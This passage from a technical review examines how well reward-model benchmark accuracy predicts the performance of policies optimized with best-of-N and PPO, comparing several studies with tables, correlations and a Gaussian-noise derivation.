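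The clearest evidence that accuracy doesn't determine regret comes from swapping the proxy and true reward. This leaves accuracy unchanged, but it changed the normalised drop ratio. The same two reward models could therefore lead to different regrets, depending on which one represented what people want.

Wen and colleagues attribute the closer relation under best-of-N to that method being more local and stable than PPO. This is plausible, but the PPO figures are noisy. In the main experiment, the Spearman correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. A further experiment with the same reward models, again without a KL penalty, gave 0.48 for PPO. The two PPO correlations therefore differ by almost as much as the best-of-N and PPO correlations in the main experiment.

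The further experiment also tested KL penalties. A coefficient of 0.05 raised the PPO correlation from 0.48 to 0.67, and a coefficient of 0.1 raised it to 0.63. But the score for the most accurate proxy fell from 0.52 to 0.40 with the smaller coefficient and 0.38 with the larger. Wen and colleagues suggest that a penalty makes PPO more predictable overall but limits how much the policy can gain, so chance has more influence on which of the good proxies comes first.

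### Which test pairs predict regret

If on-policy accuracy matters most, accuracy on test pairs written by the optimized model should predict regret best. Wen and colleagues tested this by replacing RewardBench's answers, which come from many models, with answers from one model at a time. The table shows the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio.

| Source of test answers | Best-of-N | PPO |
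|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (many models) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B (the optimized model) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

On-policy answers gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-N. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between random samples of test answers, which had a standard deviation of about 0.04.

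The quality of the test answers mattered more than their source. Accuracy was most informative for PPO when the test compared excellent answers with middling ones, and for best-of-N when it compared middling answers with poor ones. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimizes harder and so produces answers nearer the top. That makes sense for PPO, but best-of-1,280 also returns answers with extremely high proxy scores, so it is odd that comparisons between better answers weren't more informative for best-of-N.

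The correlation also depended on which prompts were used to measure accuracy. Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the result on mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt correlated at no more than 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics prompts fell to 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted the mathematics result better, at 0.31. This is probably because best-of-N treats each prompt separately, while PPO changes weights that affect every prompt. Paraphrasing some of the test prompts with GPT-4o also weakened the correlation more for PPO than for best-of-N.

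Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and to 0.67 for PPO. When Wen and colleagues used the correlation between the two models' scores, which also reflects the size of the gaps, they got 0.66 and 0.69. The improvement was small even though regret can depend heavily on gaps, perhaps because these reward models share an architecture and training data apart from the flipped labels, and so probably space their scores in similar ways.

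### A special case where accuracy determines regret

Wen and colleagues also derive the relation that should hold in a simple case. Suppose that for each prompt the score is the true reward plus independent noise, $\hat r = r^* + z$, and that both are normal with mean zero over the base policy's answers. Let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$ be their standard deviations. An optimized policy's expected true reward is then a fixed fraction of its expected score:

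$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}.$$

They write accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but it has a closed form. The correlation between score and true reward is $\rho=\sqrt d$, and two normal variables with this correlation order a random pair in the same way with probability

$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

A short calculation, not in the paper, extends this to regret. An answer that scores $k$ standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected true reward of $\rho\,k\,\sigma_r$. Best-of-N under the true reward would find an answer with a true reward of $k\,\sigma_r$, for the same $k$ on average. The proxy therefore achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the attainable gain at every N, so accuracy fully determines the normalised drop ratio.

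| Accuracy | True reward gained per point of score ($d$) | Share of attainable gain ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 31% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 95% |

These losses are far smaller than the worst cases in the theorems, because independent normal errors don't concentrate on the highest-scoring answers.

Wen and colleagues found that when the reward model trained on clean labels served as the true reward, the true reward hardly fell as optimization got stronger, as one would expect with independent normal errors. When a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped served as the true reward instead, the true reward eventually fell under nearly every proxy. The accuracies were similar in both cases, so they didn't predict this drop. The errors in the second case can't have been independent normal noise.

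### RewardBench 2 and the plateau under PPO

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured policy performance with standard tests of mathematics, coding and other skills instead of a simulated true reward. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 and a score of 60 is much better than 60% pairwise accuracy.

In the best-of-N experiment, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and the average test result was 0.87. This language model was chosen partly because it is fairly weak. Stronger ones gave the right answer so often that the choice of reward model made less difference, so the correlation would probably be lower for them.

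They then trained the same language model with PPO on 17 reward models. Its average test result before training was 54.1. (The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they are not comparable with each other.)

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Result after PPO | Result of best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
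| The same, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with only Skywork preference data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

Malik and colleagues call the first group on-policy, meaning that the reward model and the policy have the same origin, whatever the source of the test pairs. Within this group, benchmark scores barely predicted PPO results. The five reward models that scored 60.0 or more led to results between 59.5 and 60.4, while the best result, 60.7, came from one that scored 55.6. The correlation over all nine reward models is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. PPO may have reached a ceiling, since a policy trained directly on the same preference data, without a reward model, scored 60.3.

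The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. In best-of-16 they had selected good answers from the initial policy's samples, so low accuracy on those answers is an unlikely cause. PPO may have moved the policy to unfamiliar answers that these models overrate. Their scores might also be on a different scale, which would change the effective strength of the KL penalty. Lowering the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap, but this change would correct only a modest difference in scale.

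The two reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, performed worse under PPO. Despite their high scores, they also performed worse than most of the first group in best-of-16.

Malik and colleagues recommend that developers use the training recipe of the highest-scoring reward model to build a new one from the language model they want to train, rather than simply download the highest-scoring model. Their results support this for PPO, but for best-of-N the downloaded model may well be the better choice.

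### Six reward models for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two competent answers to each question, one that followed the user's wishes and one that ignored them. The researchers then used six reward models to optimize Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and a larger model graded Qwen's answers against the user's wishes.

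The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the resulting grades was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but with six models, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.45 in either direction. They reply that they measured each accuracy on around a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes the accuracies fairly precise, but the correlations are still based on only six reward models.

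InternLM2-1.8B is responsible for most of the mismatch. It had the lowest accuracy, 54%, but came second under both optimizers. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90. But there is no good reason to exclude it, and a developer who relied on accuracy would have rejected it first. Accuracy on Gemini's polished answers may be weak evidence of how a reward model ranks answers from a model as small as the policy.

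The average grade varied much more between reward models with PPO, which ran without a KL penalty, than with best-of-16. It was 0.14 at the start, and best-of-16 raised it to between 0.18 and 0.23 with every reward model. PPO raised it to 0.33 with InternLM2-7B (71% accuracy) but lowered it to 0.08 with InternLM2-20B (66% accuracy).

### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, make the stronger claim that reward models of moderate accuracy produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, and saved them at various stages of training to get a range of accuracies, from 64% to 77% for factuality. They then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, and stopped a run if the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy passed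 a limit. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

This is possible in theory, since training against an accurate reward model can be slow and some errors speed it up. But the experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, because it graded the policies with three other reward models that were each only one percentage point more accurate than the best proxy. The grading models had accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, and the best proxies had accuracies of 69%, 77% and 70%.

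Choosing the best run also biases the comparison towards moderate accuracy. If ten reward models work equally well and their policies differ only by chance, the most accurate reward model will produce the best policy just one time in ten. A fairer test would compare average results over repeated runs at each level of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models give higher and more varied rewards, which encourage the policy to explore. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation only for relevance. For factuality, the reward model that produced the best policy gave less varied rewards than the most accurate one, and for completeness it gave lower rewards on average.

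### Why the results differ

The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Source of test pairs | Optimizer | Reward models | Relation between accuracy and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Many language models | Best-of-1,280 | 10, with different label noise | Spearman 0.75 |
| | | PPO, no KL penalty | The same 10 | Spearman 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | Many language models | Best-of-16 | 113, from poor to excellent | Pearson 0.87 |
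| | | PPO with KL penalty | 9 sound ones of the same origin as the policy | Pearson −0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | Best-of-16 | 6 public ones | Spearman 0.26 |
| | | PPO, no KL penalty | The same 6 | Spearman 0.37 |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to factual questions | PPO with KL limit | One architecture at several stages of training | Best result at moderate accuracy |

Much of the disagreement comes from how widely the tested reward models vary in accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' data, adding the three models with flipped labels to the nine sound ones changes the correlation with PPO results from −0.26 to 0.88. The higher correlation reflects how easily accuracy identifies a broken reward model, but the lower one is more relevant to a developer, who usually has to choose among several good models. As a rough guide, if accuracy and results have a linear relation with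 even scatter and a correlation of 0.87, the correlation falls to 0.40 among models whose accuracies are a quarter as spread out.

Other studies fit this explanation. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the model's size, the correlation fell sharply, which they suggest was because the resulting reward models were too similar. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracies on one benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, and their correlation with the results of RLHF was only 0.37.

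The optimizer accounts for another part. Malik and colleagues found that the same reward models could be excellent for best-of-16 and poor for PPO, and Wen and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. This agrees with the theory, because PPO responds to the size of the scores as well as their order, and can move the policy much further from the answers used to measure accuracy. Ma and colleagues found a slightly higher correlation for PPO, but the difference is too uncertain to count against this.

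Wen and colleagues found little benefit in testing on the policy's own answers, but in the Pythia experiments of Razin and colleagues, on-policy and off-policy accuracy ranked the reward models differently. The difference may come from how the reward models were made. Wen and colleagues' ten models differed in their amount of random label noise, which probably lowers accuracy on answers from every source, so test pairs from any source would show which model is noisiest. The mixtures of training answers in the Pythia experiments instead improved accuracy on one source at the expense of the other. Public reward models also differ in their training data, so the Pythia experiments are probably closer to the choice that developers face. Consistent with this, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the Princeton paper on harm-aware accuracy, found a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench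 2 and the gain from training.

Range, optimizer and pair source don't explain every mismatch between accuracy and results. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys reward models that score each step of a solution, and finds a positive relation between their accuracy and the results when they guide a search for answers. But one of these models, Skywork-PRM-7B, had moderate accuracy and still ranked first in four of six tasks. The ranking also changed with the language model being guided, so a single accuracy figure for each reward model could not have predicted the ranking for every language model.

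Some researchers have proposed replacements for accuracy that correlate strongly with policy performance. *R-Align* checks the reasoning behind a reward model's verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves, and its measure had a correlation of 0.95 with RLHF results on the benchmark where accuracy had a correlation of 0.37. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measures how poorly a reward model handles altered inputs, and reports a correlation of −0.88 between this measure and the policy's performance on such inputs. Both figures need confirmation on other sets of reward models. The *R-Align* comparison includes models that the researchers had trained to reason better, so part of its correlation may reflect the difference between those models and the rest.
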